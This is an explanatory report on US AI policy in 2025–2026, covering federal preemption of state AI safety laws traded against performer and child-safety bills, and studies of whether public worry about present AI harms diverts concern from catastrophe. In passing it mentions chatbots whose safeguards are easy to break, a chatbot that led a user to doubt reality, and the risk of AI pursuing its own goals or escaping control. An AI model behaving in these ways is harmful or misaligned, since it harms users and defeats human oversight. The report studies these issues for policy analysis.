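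Eleven entertainment unions, including SAG-AFTRA and the Directors Guild, welcomed the decision to leave out the AI moratorium (Department for Professional Employees, AFL-CIO, *Arts, Entertainment, and Media Unions Applaud Exclusion of AI Moratorium*, 2025). They said that stopping states from enforcing "AI safety laws before Congress acts" would invite lawlessness. By safety laws they seem to have meant rules on deepfakes, transparency and bias, the three examples they gave. They also said they supported federal legislation to create uniform rules, so their opposition to preemption was conditional from the start.

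Days later, Trump signed an executive order telling officials to draft a national AI law that would override conflicting state laws. The White House published the resulting recommendations to Congress on March 20, 2026. According to the National Law Review, they would bar states from regulating AI development or holding developers liable when other people misuse their models, with broad exceptions. If someone used a chatbot to help make a pathogen, the victims' state might be unable to take legal action against the chatbot's developer.

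The framework also called for a federal law against the abuse of digital replicas, and that part got the creative industries' attention. SAG-AFTRA welcomed the framework, "strongly" supported the call for replica legislation, and urged Congress to pass the NO FAKES Act. The passages of the union's statement quoted in TheWrap's *SAG-AFTRA ‘Strongly Supports’ Trump’s AI Policy Framework, Says Members ‘Deserve Protection’* dealt with replicas, training and licensing, and did not mention preemption.

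The studios responded in much the same way. In its *MPA Statement on White House’s National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the Motion Picture Association explicitly responded to the section on intellectual property and creators. It praised the administration for leaving disputes over AI training to the courts and asked for swift passage of the NO FAKES Act.

SAG-AFTRA had supported SB 1047 eighteen months earlier. It also endorsed the Pro-Human AI Declaration, which came out the same month as the White House framework and called for a ban on superintelligence. Congress could ban superintelligence and also stop states from regulating AI, so these positions don't strictly contradict each other. But the union more likely judged the framework by the parts that affected its members' work, as most trade unions would.

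### The bargain of June 2026

On June 8, 2026, Axios' *White House, Hill relaunch effort to block state AI laws* reported that the White House was negotiating to preempt some state AI laws in return for supporting KOSA, the NO FAKES Act and age verification rules. Blackburn, who had blocked a proposed ban on state AI laws in 2025, was leading the talks for Congress. She was seeking the Republican nomination for governor of Tennessee and hoping for Trump's endorsement, so a deal could help her campaign, as Zweifel-Keegan pointed out in *The plan to trade kids' safety rules for AI preemption*.

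Nobody had published the package's text, and how much the states would lose was in dispute. Blackburn's office called the package "subject-matter" rather than "blanket" preemption, according to the James Madison Institute, a think tank that wanted the White House to reject the deal because it thought the bills would restrict speech online. If the package had overridden state laws only on the subjects it covered (children's safety and replicas), SB 53 and the RAISE Act would have survived. But some White House officials wanted to preempt much more, according to Mitchell's *Republicans Face Last Chance Before Midterms to Protect Kids From Online Threats* (2026).

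Mitchell also described a White House briefing for child safety groups. Of the five points officials presented, two were about preempting state AI laws, two about app stores and one about KOSA. None was about NO FAKES, perhaps because of the audience, but the omission suggests that the White House was not most worried about persuading performers.

Child safety groups were hard to satisfy. Daniel Cochrane of the Institute for Family Studies said preemption of state laws should go no further than the federal protections that came with it. Another advocate grew suspicious because Meta had reportedly dropped its opposition. By June 24, the House and Senate were still far apart and White House officials disagreed among themselves, according to Axios' *The kids' online safety push gets more complicated* (2026).

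The performers kept campaigning for their bill during the talks. On June 16, TheWrap reported that a SAG-AFTRA letter supporting the NO FAKES Act had 16,000 signatures (Fuster, *SAG-AFTRA's Anti-Deepfake Bill Endorsement Draws 16,000 Signatures*, 2026). The signers were asking for a law against replicas, so the signature count isn't evidence of what they thought of the trade.

### What the federal proposals offered

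| Proposal in 2026 | For creators | On dangerous models | State laws |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blackburn's draft, March | Control over replicas; unlicensed training is not fair use | Developers must take part in federal evaluation before release | Keeps laws that apply generally |
| Great American AI Act, draft, June | No rights over voice or likeness | Public risk plans, incident reports, outside audits | Blocks laws on AI development for three years |
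| Blackburn's package with the White House, June | NO FAKES Act | None among the listed bills | Scope in dispute |
| Senate talks, September | None among the reported terms | Duty to design against catastrophe; power to block a release | Overrides state AI laws |

Sen. Marsha Blackburn's draft would have set up a Department of Energy program to study loss of control over AI and its use as a weapon, and no company could have released an advanced system without complying, according to her office's *TRUMP AMERICA AI Act Section-by-Section*. That is stricter than SB 53. Her December 2025 outline would have blocked state laws on how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk, as the law firm Jones Walker noted, and would "largely" have preempted state replica laws. The Authors Guild welcomed the March version, which would have settled the dispute over AI training in authors' favor.

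Three months later, the bills listed in the package she was negotiating with the White House still included NO FAKES, the draft's provision for performers, but not its evaluation program for dangerous models, which had apparently been dropped. The list came from anonymous sources and spokespeople, so a full text might have differed.

The Great American AI Act draft, by Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, has detailed rules on catastrophic risk but would give performers nothing. It defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk of killing or injuring more than 50 people or causing over $1 billion in damage. Large developers would have to hire federally licensed auditors within a year and again every six months, and would face fines of up to $1 million a day. Trahan's office confirmed that the draft would override California's AB 2013, a law creators valued because it makes developers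 publish summaries of their training data, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The ELVIS Act would probably survive, because the draft would not override state laws on distributing and using AI.

Whether this draft would weaken the safety laws is debatable. It would replace them with similar national rules and add regular audits, which California's law lacks. But New York would lose its 72-hour deadline and its larger fines. Brad Carson, the president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, said the draft would turn a floor into a ceiling, and he called preemption a "generational mistake". The strongest argument on his side is that a state that noticed a new danger in the first year would be unable to regulate how companies develop models until the clause expired after three years.

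By September, negotiations had shifted toward catastrophic risk. Senators John Thune, Cruz and Amy Klobuchar were negotiating a bill that would require the most advanced developers to design against catastrophe and let the government block unsafe models, while overriding state AI laws (Stan, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, 2026). Cruz said they were working on biological and nuclear threats. The bill would trade preemption for federal safety rules, which is a more natural exchange than trading it for a law on cloned voices.

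### A shared threat and a separate deal

In 2025, songwriters, bereaved mothers and researchers worried about pathogens all had to defeat the same clause, a proposed federal ban on state AI laws, and they could oppose it without understanding one another's concerns. Safety advocates even had a reason to point out flaws in the clause's protection for singers, as Americans for Responsible Innovation did, because keeping Senator Marsha Blackburn dissatisfied kept the ban from passing.

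A package deal removes that shared interest. Once performers have NO FAKES and parents have KOSA, neither group loses much if Congress cancels a state law on frontier models, and the law's remaining defenders are fewer and less famous. Performers were probably easier to satisfy than parents. They wanted one bill, which OpenAI, YouTube and TikTok had already endorsed, so it was a small concession for the AI industry.

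The two years differ less than they seem to, because the June 2025 compromise was already a separate deal. It offered exemptions for musicians, children and laws that apply generally, but it would probably still have blocked state laws written specifically for frontier models. It failed partly because companies could challenge the exemptions in court, so they offered little protection. The 2026 version was more dangerous to the safety laws because a federal right over one's own voice would have been a much better offer.

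That has not happened yet. The June package stalled, and Cruz blocked NO FAKES on the Senate floor on September 30. CBS News' *As AI rhetoric heats up, Congress stalls on action* reported that month that some House Democrats wanted to delay the recess until Congress passed AI safeguards. States kept legislating despite Trump's warning (ABC News, *Trump tried to block state AI regulations*, 2026). Florida's Republican governor, Ron DeSantis, attacked the revived plan.

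In early December 2026, SB 53 and the RAISE Act were still in force, and Congress had passed no general preemption of state AI laws. The privacy group EPIC was arguing that no president or agency could erase state laws without Congress, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). In *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, Smith (2026) expects the Democrats' midterm victory to leave the patchwork of state laws in place, but thinks it could also bring a federal standard. NO FAKES will probably need a new sponsor to reintroduce it in the next Congress, and its supporters could then decide whether to accept it as part of a law that also cancels SB 53. SAG-AFTRA has lobbied for both kinds of law, so it is well placed to refuse such a deal, but it has not had to choose between them.

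## Does worry about present AI harms reduce worry about catastrophe?

Senators can trade a law on cloned voices for limits on state safety laws, but voters may not weigh the two against each other. Someone who reads about fake nude images of a singer might then worry less about an AI disaster, more, or the same amount. Researchers have much more carefully tested the opposite question, whether worry about catastrophe reduces worry about present harms, because people began to complain prominently after ChatGPT's release that extinction was getting too much attention and present harms too little.

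### The older accusation of distraction

The complaint predates ChatGPT. In 2016, Kate Crawford and Ryan Calo argued in *Nature* that fears about AI's future were distracting researchers from the real risks of systems already in use.

In March 2023, Elon Musk and others signed an open letter calling for a temporary halt to AI development. Geoffrey Hinton left Google that May and warned of AI's dangers. Mittelstadt and Wachter (2023), two professors at the Oxford Internet Institute, replied that experts had been describing AI's present risks for years and that people should focus on those instead of science fiction.

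*Nature* took up the complaint that June in an editorial, *Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today*. The editorial argued that the image of an all-powerful machine makes countries race to build it, which brings technology companies investment and weakens the case for regulating them. It also argued that this image lets a narrow group of executives and technologists dominate the conversation while other communities are left out.

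AlgorithmWatch, a European nonprofit that monitors automated decisions, has published a harsher version. In *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, Kayser-Bril (2026) compares AI executives, who respond to evidence of harm by talking about larger future harms, with cigarette makers, who responded by asking for more research. He notes that in September 2023 Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, repeated the extinction warning, praised American companies' voluntary rules seconds later, and within months wanted to weaken the European Union's AI Act. In its milder formal position, AlgorithmWatch (2025) takes long-term risks seriously but objects to superintelligence getting outsized attention when highly capable models already need rules.

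### Do the premises hold?

Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, restated the accusation of distraction as a formal argument. Its first premise is that talk of existential risk increases hype and investment, lets executives dominate policy debates, helps companies steer discussion toward the future, and leads politicians to write laws about future AI. Its second premise is that these effects distract people from present harms. For each effect, they asked whether it exists, whether such talk caused it, and whether it would distract anyone.

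Funding for generative AI rose nearly eightfold in a year, to $25.2 billion, but ChatGPT is a simpler explanation for both the investment and the fear. Executives are prominent in AI policy, as they have been in tobacco and energy, but in those industries they usually played down the risks. Swoboda and colleagues found little sign that companies consistently steer discussion toward the future. Google, for example, took Gemini's image generator offline in 2024 after it produced biased and historically inaccurate pictures. Governor Newsom signed bills on deepfakes and vetoed the bill on catastrophic risk.

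The Google example is their weakest, since a company can fix an embarrassing product and still talk about the distant future when it lobbies. They also concede that some trade-offs are real. For instance, removing biased material from training data may do little to prevent a loss of control. One of them, Risto Uuk, works for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against superintelligence, so they are not neutral either.

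OpenAI, Google and Meta all opposed SB 1047, a bill that took the extinction warnings seriously, which is awkward for Kayser-Bril's theory. He could fairly answer that a company may welcome frightening talk and still fight binding rules. But that concerns the companies' motives, and even a cynical warning may not distract people from present harms. The European Union still adopted rules on harms such as discrimination in its 2024 AI Act.

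The philosopher Huw Price objected to *Nature*'s editorial on different grounds. *Big bang, low bar* (Price, 2024) argues that the worse a possible disaster is, the less likely it has to be before people can safely ignore it. Price takes commercial aviation's rate of roughly one serious accident per ten million flights as a crude upper limit on acceptable risk for a technology that might cause human extinction. In his view, *Nature*'s editors could not possibly have been sure enough to dismiss the danger. His argument implies that extinction deserves some attention even if other problems get a little less, but it doesn't establish whether they do get less, which is an empirical question.

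### Three experiments with headlines

The best evidence on this question comes from Hoes and Gilardi (2025), *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. The two University of Zurich political scientists ran three online experiments with 10,800 people in total. They preregistered the experiments, publishing their hypotheses before collecting data so that they could not quietly report only the ones the data supported.

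| Study | Date | Participants |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | February 1, 2024 | 3,000 Americans |
| 2 | May 21, 2024 | 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons |
| 3 | June 13, 2024 | 4,800 Americans |

Each study assigned people to one of four groups. Three groups each read five headlines with short lead texts. One group read about AI's existential risks, another about its immediate risks and the third about its benefits. The fourth, a control group, read no headlines. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines, all in the style of the *New York Times*, so that differences in tone or political slant would not affect the results.

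Participants then rated statements about what AI might do. The first study asked about AI's "capability", meaning how likely AI was to cause a harm or to be able to cause it. Hoes and Gilardi realized that people might be mixing up two judgments when they answered, so the second study asked separately how likely each outcome was within ten years and how large its impact would be. The third study asked about capability, likelihood and impact.

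These are the effects of the existential headlines on average ratings. A p-value is the probability of seeing an effect at least this large if the headlines did nothing, and researchers usually look for one below 0.05. Because Hoes and Gilardi tested many hypotheses, some of which would pass by chance, they also calculated stricter, adjusted p-values. A value of 0.00 means less than 0.005.

| What people rated | Study | Scale | Effect | p | Adjusted p |
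|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential risks | 1 | 1–5 | +0.28 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.04 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate risks | 1 | 1–5 | +0.18 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.02 | 0.22 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.27 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood of immediate risks | 2 | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.03 | 0.37 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.59 | 0.71 |
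| Impact of immediate risks | 2 | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.00 | 0.051 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.45 | 0.67 |

The headlines about extinction made people rate AI as modestly more capable of causing it. The average rise was 0.25 points, the same as if one person in four had moved up by one point. In the first study, the same headlines also raised ratings of AI's capability to cause immediate harms, which is the opposite of what distraction would produce. That effect was smaller in the third study and was not statistically significant after the adjustment.

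Only one result supports the accusation. In the second study, people who had read about extinction rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower, with an adjusted p-value of 0.051, just above the usual threshold of 0.05. Perhaps a biased hiring tool seems less serious to someone who has just read about extinction. The third study did not find this drop. Its coefficient and p-value imply a margin of error of about 0.3 points either way, so the true effect there was probably between a drop of 0.2 and a rise of 0.4. But half of the second study's participants were British and none of the third's were, so the third study doesn't rule out an effect among Britons.

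In the third study, every group thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and more likely to cause them. They rated the impact of the two about equally, which is odd because existential harms include human extinction. Some participants may have been rating how AI would affect their own lives, or may have found extinction hard to take literally.

The experiments measured beliefs minutes after people read a few headlines, so they did not test the effects of months of news coverage. Rating a risk is also different from treating it as a priority. In the University of Zurich's announcement, Hoes said that discussion of long-term risks was "not automatically" at the expense of alertness to present ones. Arvind Narayanan, a Princeton computer scientist who had made the distraction argument, said when the study came out that he had been wrong. He distinguished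 distraction in individual opinions, which Hoes and Gilardi had studied, from distraction among the coalitions that influence policy. He thought events had not confirmed the second kind either.

### The missing reverse test

Hoes and Gilardi's experiments could test whether complaints like the creative workers' reduce worry about catastrophe, because they included both a group that read about immediate harms and a control group. Their article plots every group's ratings of existential risk from the third study, but gives no effect size or p-value for the difference between these two groups. It evaluates only whether attention to existential risk distracts people from immediate harms.

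Worry about present harms could reduce worry about catastrophe even if the reverse is not true. Extinction headlines describe an extremely powerful AI, and a reader who believes in such a machine can easily believe that it also spreads lies or takes jobs. But a story about a crude fake video might make AI look like a shoddy tool that unpleasant people misuse, and the reader may then find it harder to imagine the same technology escaping human control.

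On the other hand, a story about any harm may make people trust AI companies less, and that distrust may make them worry more about larger dangers. The first study makes this plausible, because it found a spillover from extinction headlines to worry about immediate harms. But Hoes and Gilardi also ran a factor analysis, which groups answers that rise and fall together. Existential and immediate risks fell into separate groups, so people do not seem to have a single level of fear about everything AI might do.

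The comparison would be easy to make because Hoes and Gilardi deposited their data and code publicly in Harvard Dataverse. But it would not show the effect of stories about famous victims, because the headlines covered immediate harms in general. A better experiment would show some people a story about Taylor Swift or Scarlett Johansson and others the same story about an unknown woman, then ask both groups how much they worry about extinction.

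### Which messages make people act

Trippenbach and colleagues tested what might move people to sign a petition or contact a representative. They were campaigners at the Seismic Foundation and allied groups, so they had a practical interest in finding a message that works.

A survey on October 20 and 21, 2025 tested 18 messages, three on each of six themes, with 1,063 Americans. Each person answered 15 questions. Each question showed four messages at random, and the person picked the most and least compelling. A typical respondent therefore saw each message about three times, in different sets of four.

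Messages about jobs scored highest, followed by those about children. Messages about weapons of mass destruction did modestly well, especially with Trump voters and the oldest respondents. People were more likely to pick messages on inequality, mental health and existential risk as the least persuasive. Existential risk came last overall and was worst or second-worst in most groups, though it came fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24.

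Trippenbach and colleagues offer psychological reasons for this. People avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth, and engage more with dangers that resemble their own experience. They accept that *The Day After*, a 1983 television film about nuclear war, raised public concern, which seems to be a counterexample. They answer that its viewers had seen photographs of Hiroshima and that many remembered the Second World War.

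The weapons result is some evidence against the idea that people ignore catastrophe. An AI-assisted biological attack is a catastrophic risk, and messages about weapons did better than messages about inequality and mental health, which are present harms. The message about human extinction failed. Each theme had only three messages, so one weak message can also lower a theme's score considerably. A message about an AI therapist that made its user doubt reality lowered the mental health score, and without it the theme would have averaged about zero.

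The test does not show that worry about jobs reduces worry about extinction, because it measured each person's preferences only once. None of its six themes covered deepfakes or copied art, which were the creative workers' own complaints. The focus groups also cast some doubt on the winning theme. Participants cared a great deal about jobs, but they rarely connected their own risk to politics and often thought it was up to them to retrain.

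A campaign may not need to persuade people about catastrophe to win their support for AI policies. Engagious (2026), a message-testing firm, found that people backed six policies whether or not they worried about catastrophic risk. These included a "kill switch" for AI in a crisis, stronger export controls on chips, and letting states pass safety laws if Congress does nothing. The firm had less success persuading people to worry. Its argument, which cited warnings from Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, convinced liberals fairly well but not conservatives.

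### Did the worries rise together?

Polls can track public opinion through the strikes and scandals, while experiments measure reactions to a few minutes' reading. But Our World in Data warns that few polls on AI are long-running and comparable, since most surveys cover a single point in time. YouGov's polls are among the few that repeat the same questions.

On April 3, 2023, a month before the writers' strike, YouGov (2023) asked 20,810 American adults how concerned they were that AI would cause the end of the human race. Some 46% were very or somewhat concerned. When YouGov (2023) repeated the question on November 20, after both strikes had ended, the figure was 43%. It was 36% about a year later, according to the trade site MarketingProfs. Then it rose again, as YouGov (2025) reported alongside the firm's questions on jobs and deepfakes:

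| Survey | What had recently happened | Concerned AI will end the human race | Workers concerned about losing their job or hours | Very concerned about deepfakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2023 | Open letter calling for a pause | 46% | – | – |
| July 2023 | Writers on strike | – | 35% | – |
| November 2023 | Both strikes over | 43% | – | – |
| March 2024 | Swift images | – | 35% | – |
| August 2024 | Johansson's complaint about Sky | – | 34% | – |
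| November–December 2024 | SB 1047 veto, presidential election | 36% | – | – |
| March 2025 | Silent album in Britain | 37% | – | 58% |
| June 2025 | TAKE IT DOWN Act signed | 43% | 35% | 63% |

Worry about extinction fell by three points during the strikes, which could easily be sampling error. If the strikes had diverted that worry, another worry should have grown, but workers' concern about their own jobs was flat from July 2023 to June 2025. Gallup did find an increase in fear of becoming obsolete in 2023, but it was comparing with 2021, before ChatGPT existed, so the strikes may not explain the increase.

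The fall from 43% to 36% is harder to dismiss, because the diversion hypothesis predicts it and it happened between November 2023 and the end of 2024, when both the Swift images and the dispute over Sky occurred. But there are no readings in between, so the fall could have come before the Swift images in January 2024 or after the Sky dispute in May. The alarm that followed ChatGPT's release may have worn off, or the election may have drawn attention away from other subjects. YouGov's deepfake figures begin in March 2025, too late to show whether worry about deepfakes grew as worry about catastrophe shrank.

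Later events fit diversion less well. Worry about extinction was back at 43% by June 2025, although creative workers were still speaking out. In the three months before that survey, Elton John attacked the British government over AI training and the NO FAKES Act returned to Congress. Over the same period, the shares of Americans who were very concerned about deepfakes, dependence on technology, lost creativity and fewer face-to-face meetings each rose by five points. Such an even rise looks more like a general souring on AI than the effect of any one story. It could also be partly chance, because the same 1,112 people answered every question, and an unusually anxious sample would raise all the figures at once.

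Pew Research Center (2025) reported that 50% of Americans were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life, up from 37% in 2021. Nearly all of that increase came between December 2022 (38%) and August 2023 (52%). In those eight months ChatGPT spread, researchers published the extinction statement and Hollywood went on strike, so the timing doesn't favor any one explanation.

Pew asked people who rated AI's risks to society as high to explain why in their own words, and the most common answer was that AI would weaken human skills and connections. That concern is closer to what screenwriters and illustrators say about AI than to a warning about pathogens. But teachers and parents say it too, and people who use chatbots can come to it on their own.

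Job worries grew in 2026. The Quinnipiac University Poll (2026) has asked employed Americans three times how concerned they are that AI might make their jobs obsolete. The share who were very or somewhat concerned was 24% in May 2023, three weeks into the writers' strike, 21% in April 2025 and 30% in March 2026. Quinnipiac University had found in 2025 that Americans expected AI to eliminate jobs, but that workers did not expect to lose their own. Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026) also found that worry about job losses was rising.

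Worry about catastrophe was also high by then. Quinnipiac University reported on September 30, 2026, that 73% of Americans were concerned about AI as a potential threat to human survival. Brian O'Neill, the university's associate dean of computing, said people were much more worried about humans using AI to harm others. AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (October 2026) put the share who hold that view at 64%, somewhat higher than in Blue Rose Research's March survey, though the two pollsters may have worded the question differently. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) found that most Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it.

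In 2026, worries about jobs and human survival were both high, which counts against the idea that one simply reduces the other. This doesn't show that creative workers amplified the fear of extinction, because both worries had more direct causes. AI systems were doing more office work, and Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic on September 8 had put extinction in the news three weeks before Quinnipiac published its poll.

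Internet searches are a separate measure of attention. Trippenbach and colleagues found that searches for "AI extinction" stayed extremely low after the 2023 statement. Searches for "AI regulation" were near zero until late August 2025, when the press reported on teenagers who had died by suicide after talking to chatbots. The Hollywood strikes, the Swift images and the dispute over Sky produced no comparable rise. A large spike can make earlier, smaller ones look flat on a chart, but the contrast suggests that grieving parents did more than celebrities to get people to search for AI regulation.

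### Liberals became more worried and conservatives did not

In 2023, 42% of liberals and 45% of conservatives were concerned about AI ending humanity. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports later figures of 61% and 44%. An Economist/YouGov poll from September 2026 found a similar split, with 53% of Democrats, 45% of independents and 29% of Republicans calling AI's risks very serious (YouGov, *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly*, 2026).

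If creative workers amplified worry about catastrophe, the effect should be strongest among people who follow and sympathize with them. Liberals are probably more likely to sympathize with Hollywood's unions, so this pattern is consistent with amplification. But politics is a more likely cause. By 2026 Trump was calling for fewer state rules on AI, which gave liberals who distrusted him a new reason to distrust the industry. Musk's role in the Republican Party may have had a similar effect.

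Clearer Thinking, a group that runs online psychology studies, asked Americans about 16 concerns, including AI copying artists' work without compensation, lost jobs and deepfakes. It found that political alignment had no significant effect on overall concern. This can be consistent with YouGov's results, because people of both parties may dislike deepfakes equally while disagreeing about extinction. Clearer Thinking's finding suggests that creative workers' issues could reach conservatives whom warnings about extinction don't reach.

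### How the question changes the answer

Polls about the same danger, taken within a few months of each other, range from almost nobody to nearly three-quarters of the public:

| Question in 2026 | Result |
|---|---|
| What is the country's most important problem? (Gallup, July) | Under 0.5% name computers or technology |
| What are your two top issues? (Jain, May–June) | 6% list AI |
| Is AI likely to cause human extinction? (Jain, May–June) | 27% say it is likely |
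| Could AI end humanity? (reported in September) | 63% fear that it could |
| How concerned are you about a threat to human survival? (Quinnipiac, September) | 73% are concerned |

The 63% figure comes from Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* (2026). These results can all be right, because a person can be somewhat concerned about an event she thinks has a 5% chance of happening, as she might be about a house fire. She would answer yes to Quinnipiac and no to Jain, and could still tell Gallup that prices are the country's biggest problem.

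The gap dates from the earliest polls. In May 2023, Reuters and Ipsos found that 61% of Americans thought AI could threaten humanity (Meyer, 2023, *Most Americans see A.I. as an existential threat*). YouGov's question about being "concerned" had drawn 46% the month before. Much or all of that 15-point difference could come from the wording, so the two figures don't show that fear rose that much in six weeks. Treating Quinnipiac's 73% in 2026 and YouGov's 43% from a year earlier as a trend would risk the same mistake, because the two polls asked different questions.

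Asking about one danger alone also makes it look more important. In a follow-up to its April 2023 poll, YouGov found that at least four other possible causes of extinction concerned more people than AI did. In another YouGov survey, 41% were concerned that "a technology" would end the human race, in a question that didn't mention AI, while 84% were concerned about technology's effect on misinformation and 83% about its effect on privacy. Respondents didn't have to choose between these concerns, and about twice as many were concerned about the immediate harms as about extinction.

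Forced-choice questions create a different problem because they can miss changes in how much people worry. Suppose a man rates his worry about deepfakes at 6 out of 10 and his worry about extinction at 5, then raises them to 9 and 6 after a scandal over fake images. If pollsters ask him to rate each danger, they will find that both worries grew, which looks like amplification. But if they ask him only which danger is more important, he will choose deepfakes both times and they will see no change.

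Suppose a person rates his fear of deepfakes at 5 and his fear of extinction at 6, and a deepfake scandal raises them to 9 and 7. His ratings show amplification because he fears extinction more than before, and his ranking shows diversion because deepfakes are now his top concern. A group that wants him to sign a petition about extinction is less likely to succeed if he signs only one petition a year, but more likely if he signs petitions about everything that frightens him.

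Rankings can exaggerate trade-offs because one item must fall whenever another rises, while ratings can hide them because people can rate every danger at 9. A fair test of whether present harms divert worry from catastrophe would ask the same people both kinds of question before and after a scandal. Hoes and Gilardi included both ranking and rating questions in their first two studies, so their deposited data may already allow a better test than the one they published.

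## How did news coverage and government bodies divide their attention?

Newsrooms and legislatures could still face a trade-off between attention to one AI harm and attention to another, even though polls and experiments have mostly failed to find one in individuals. A voter can grow more worried about deepfakes and extinction at the same time, but an editor has to choose which story leads the front page, and a Senate committee has to choose a subject for each hearing.

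### Which AI harms made the news

For *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025), Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos collected online articles about AI published between January 2022 and October 2024 by news sites in the United States, Britain, India, Australia, Israel and South Africa. They used GPT-4o to find 12,385 articles that reported a harmful effect of AI and to sort those effects into seven categories from the MIT AI Risk Repository, a catalog that merges dozens of earlier lists of AI risks.

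| Category | Share of American articles on AI harms |
|---|---|
| Socioeconomic and environmental harm | 37.3% |
| Malicious use | 31.1% |
| Discrimination and toxic content | 20.2% |
| Failures of AI safety and reliability | 20.0% |
| Misinformation | 19.5% |

One article could report several harms, so the shares add up to more than 100%, and a rise in one category did not require a fall in another. The order also varied by country. British outlets covered malicious use slightly more often than socioeconomic harm, while South African outlets covered socioeconomic harm far more often.

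American outlets also differed by political leaning. Malicious use appeared in 43.1% of articles from right-leaning outlets, but some of those stories were about AI companies or the government using AI to suppress conservative opinions. Socioeconomic harm appeared in 25.7% of articles from right-leaning outlets, compared with 36.7% from left-leaning outlets.

When right-leaning outlets covered AI safety, they focused on extinction and loss of control, while left-leaning outlets wrote more about chatbots with safeguards that were easy to break. Allaham and colleagues based this contrast on examples and did not count the extinction stories, and their right-leaning group contained only about 460 articles. If the contrast is real, it is somewhat surprising that YouGov found fear of extinction growing among liberals and not among conservatives. Either the coverage changed after October 2024, or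 people got their views on extinction elsewhere.

### Why these categories cannot isolate celebrity stories

The repository puts sexual deepfakes and impersonation under malicious use, together with cyberattacks and AI-assisted weapons. A one-for-one shift in coverage from bioweapons to Taylor Swift would therefore not change the malicious use share. Illustrators' lost income falls under socioeconomic harm, which also includes data centers' electricity use. A single category covers both extinction and chatbots that give wrong answers.

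The published figures also pool 34 months of news, so they can't show the week-to-week changes that a claim of diversion is about. Allaham and colleagues could retrieve only 17.5% of the articles they looked for, mainly because of paywalls and dead links. Their sample therefore provides little evidence about newspapers that charge readers. It also doesn't show which stories led a front page.

The archive they used could still support a better test. It covers the Hollywood strikes, the Swift images, the dispute over Sky and the veto of SB 1047. A researcher could count the AI stories each week that mention a performer, a creative union or copyright, and compare them with the number that mention extinction, loss of control or AI-assisted weapons. When the first count jumps, the second should drop below its usual level if the creative stories divert attention, or rise, perhaps after a short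 delay, if they amplify it.

Bylines would also help show whether the subjects competed for reporters' time. If entertainment reporters wrote most of the strike stories, those stories took little time from the technology reporters who covered extinction, and the two subjects competed mainly for prominence and readers. If the same technology reporters wrote about Swift one week and SB 1047 the next, a scandal could have taken time from their coverage of AI policy or given them a reason to return to it.

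### What state committees and federal documents mentioned

Two studies applied the same MIT repository's finer list of 24 risks to government documents. *Regulating AI* (Migineishvili, Thakur and colleagues, 2026) covers reports by 18 state committees that governors or legislatures had asked to study AI. *Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability* (Hung, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) covers 684 federal documents about AI from January 2020 to January 2026, including proposed bills, laws and executive orders.

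| Risk | State reports that mention it | Federal documents that mention it | Federal documents that treat it in detail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Devaluation of human effort, including art, music and writing | 11% | 16 | 0 |
| Inequality and worse jobs | 44% | 36 | 7 |
| Fraud, scams and manipulation, including sexual deepfakes | 44% | 160 | 62 |
| Cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm | 16% | 112 | 48 |
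| AI with dangerous capabilities | 11% | 123 | 40 |
| AI pursuing its own goals | 0% | 38 | 10 |

Two of these federal counts, 112 and 160, may be swapped. An appendix to Hung and colleagues' paper gives the definition of fraud under the weapons category and the definition of weapons under the fraud category. Either way, more than a hundred documents mention each risk.

The state committees rarely discussed catastrophe. None of their 18 reports mentioned AI pursuing its own goals, although 48% of the research documents in the repository do. Only three reports seem to have mentioned weapons or mass harm. (The text of the paper gives 13% instead of 16%, but 13% does not match any whole number of reports out of 18.) Only two mentioned the creative workers' complaint about the value of their work. Discrimination appeared in 61% of the reports, and a lack of transparency in half.

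Creators barely appear in these reports either, so they can't have crowded out catastrophic risks. Deepfakes are a better candidate, because fraud and manipulation appeared in 44% of the reports, but that category also includes ordinary scams, which officials could have covered without any celebrity influence. The 18 states don't include Tennessee, where performers won important legislation, or New York, where safety advocates did, so the sample misses two of the places where these groups were most likely to have had influence.

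The reports also reflect whom the committees listened to. New Jersey's committee drew on 35 outside participants, including 19 from industry, 11 from universities and only three from civic groups. Migineishvili and colleagues found that labor organizations and community groups generally had fewer seats than industry and government. Screenwriters and researchers who feared a pandemic would both have struggled to be heard on such committees.

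The federal documents covered catastrophic risks far more than creative work. Of the 684 documents, 16 mentioned the devaluation of human effort, and none discussed it in detail. National security probably explains much of the gap, since 415 of the documents mentioned that sector, and defense officials care about weapons whether or not anyone campaigns about them.

The federal count also understates the creators' presence. The database Hung and colleagues used generally leaves out laws not written specifically for AI, such as copyright law, and it excludes court cases. A bill on voice cloning would fit more naturally under impersonation than under devaluation of art. Each document is counted once, so a minor clause in a spending bill counts the same as a major executive order. The totals are a reasonable guide to what federal officials wrote about, but not to how they spent their time.

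### Who testified in the Senate

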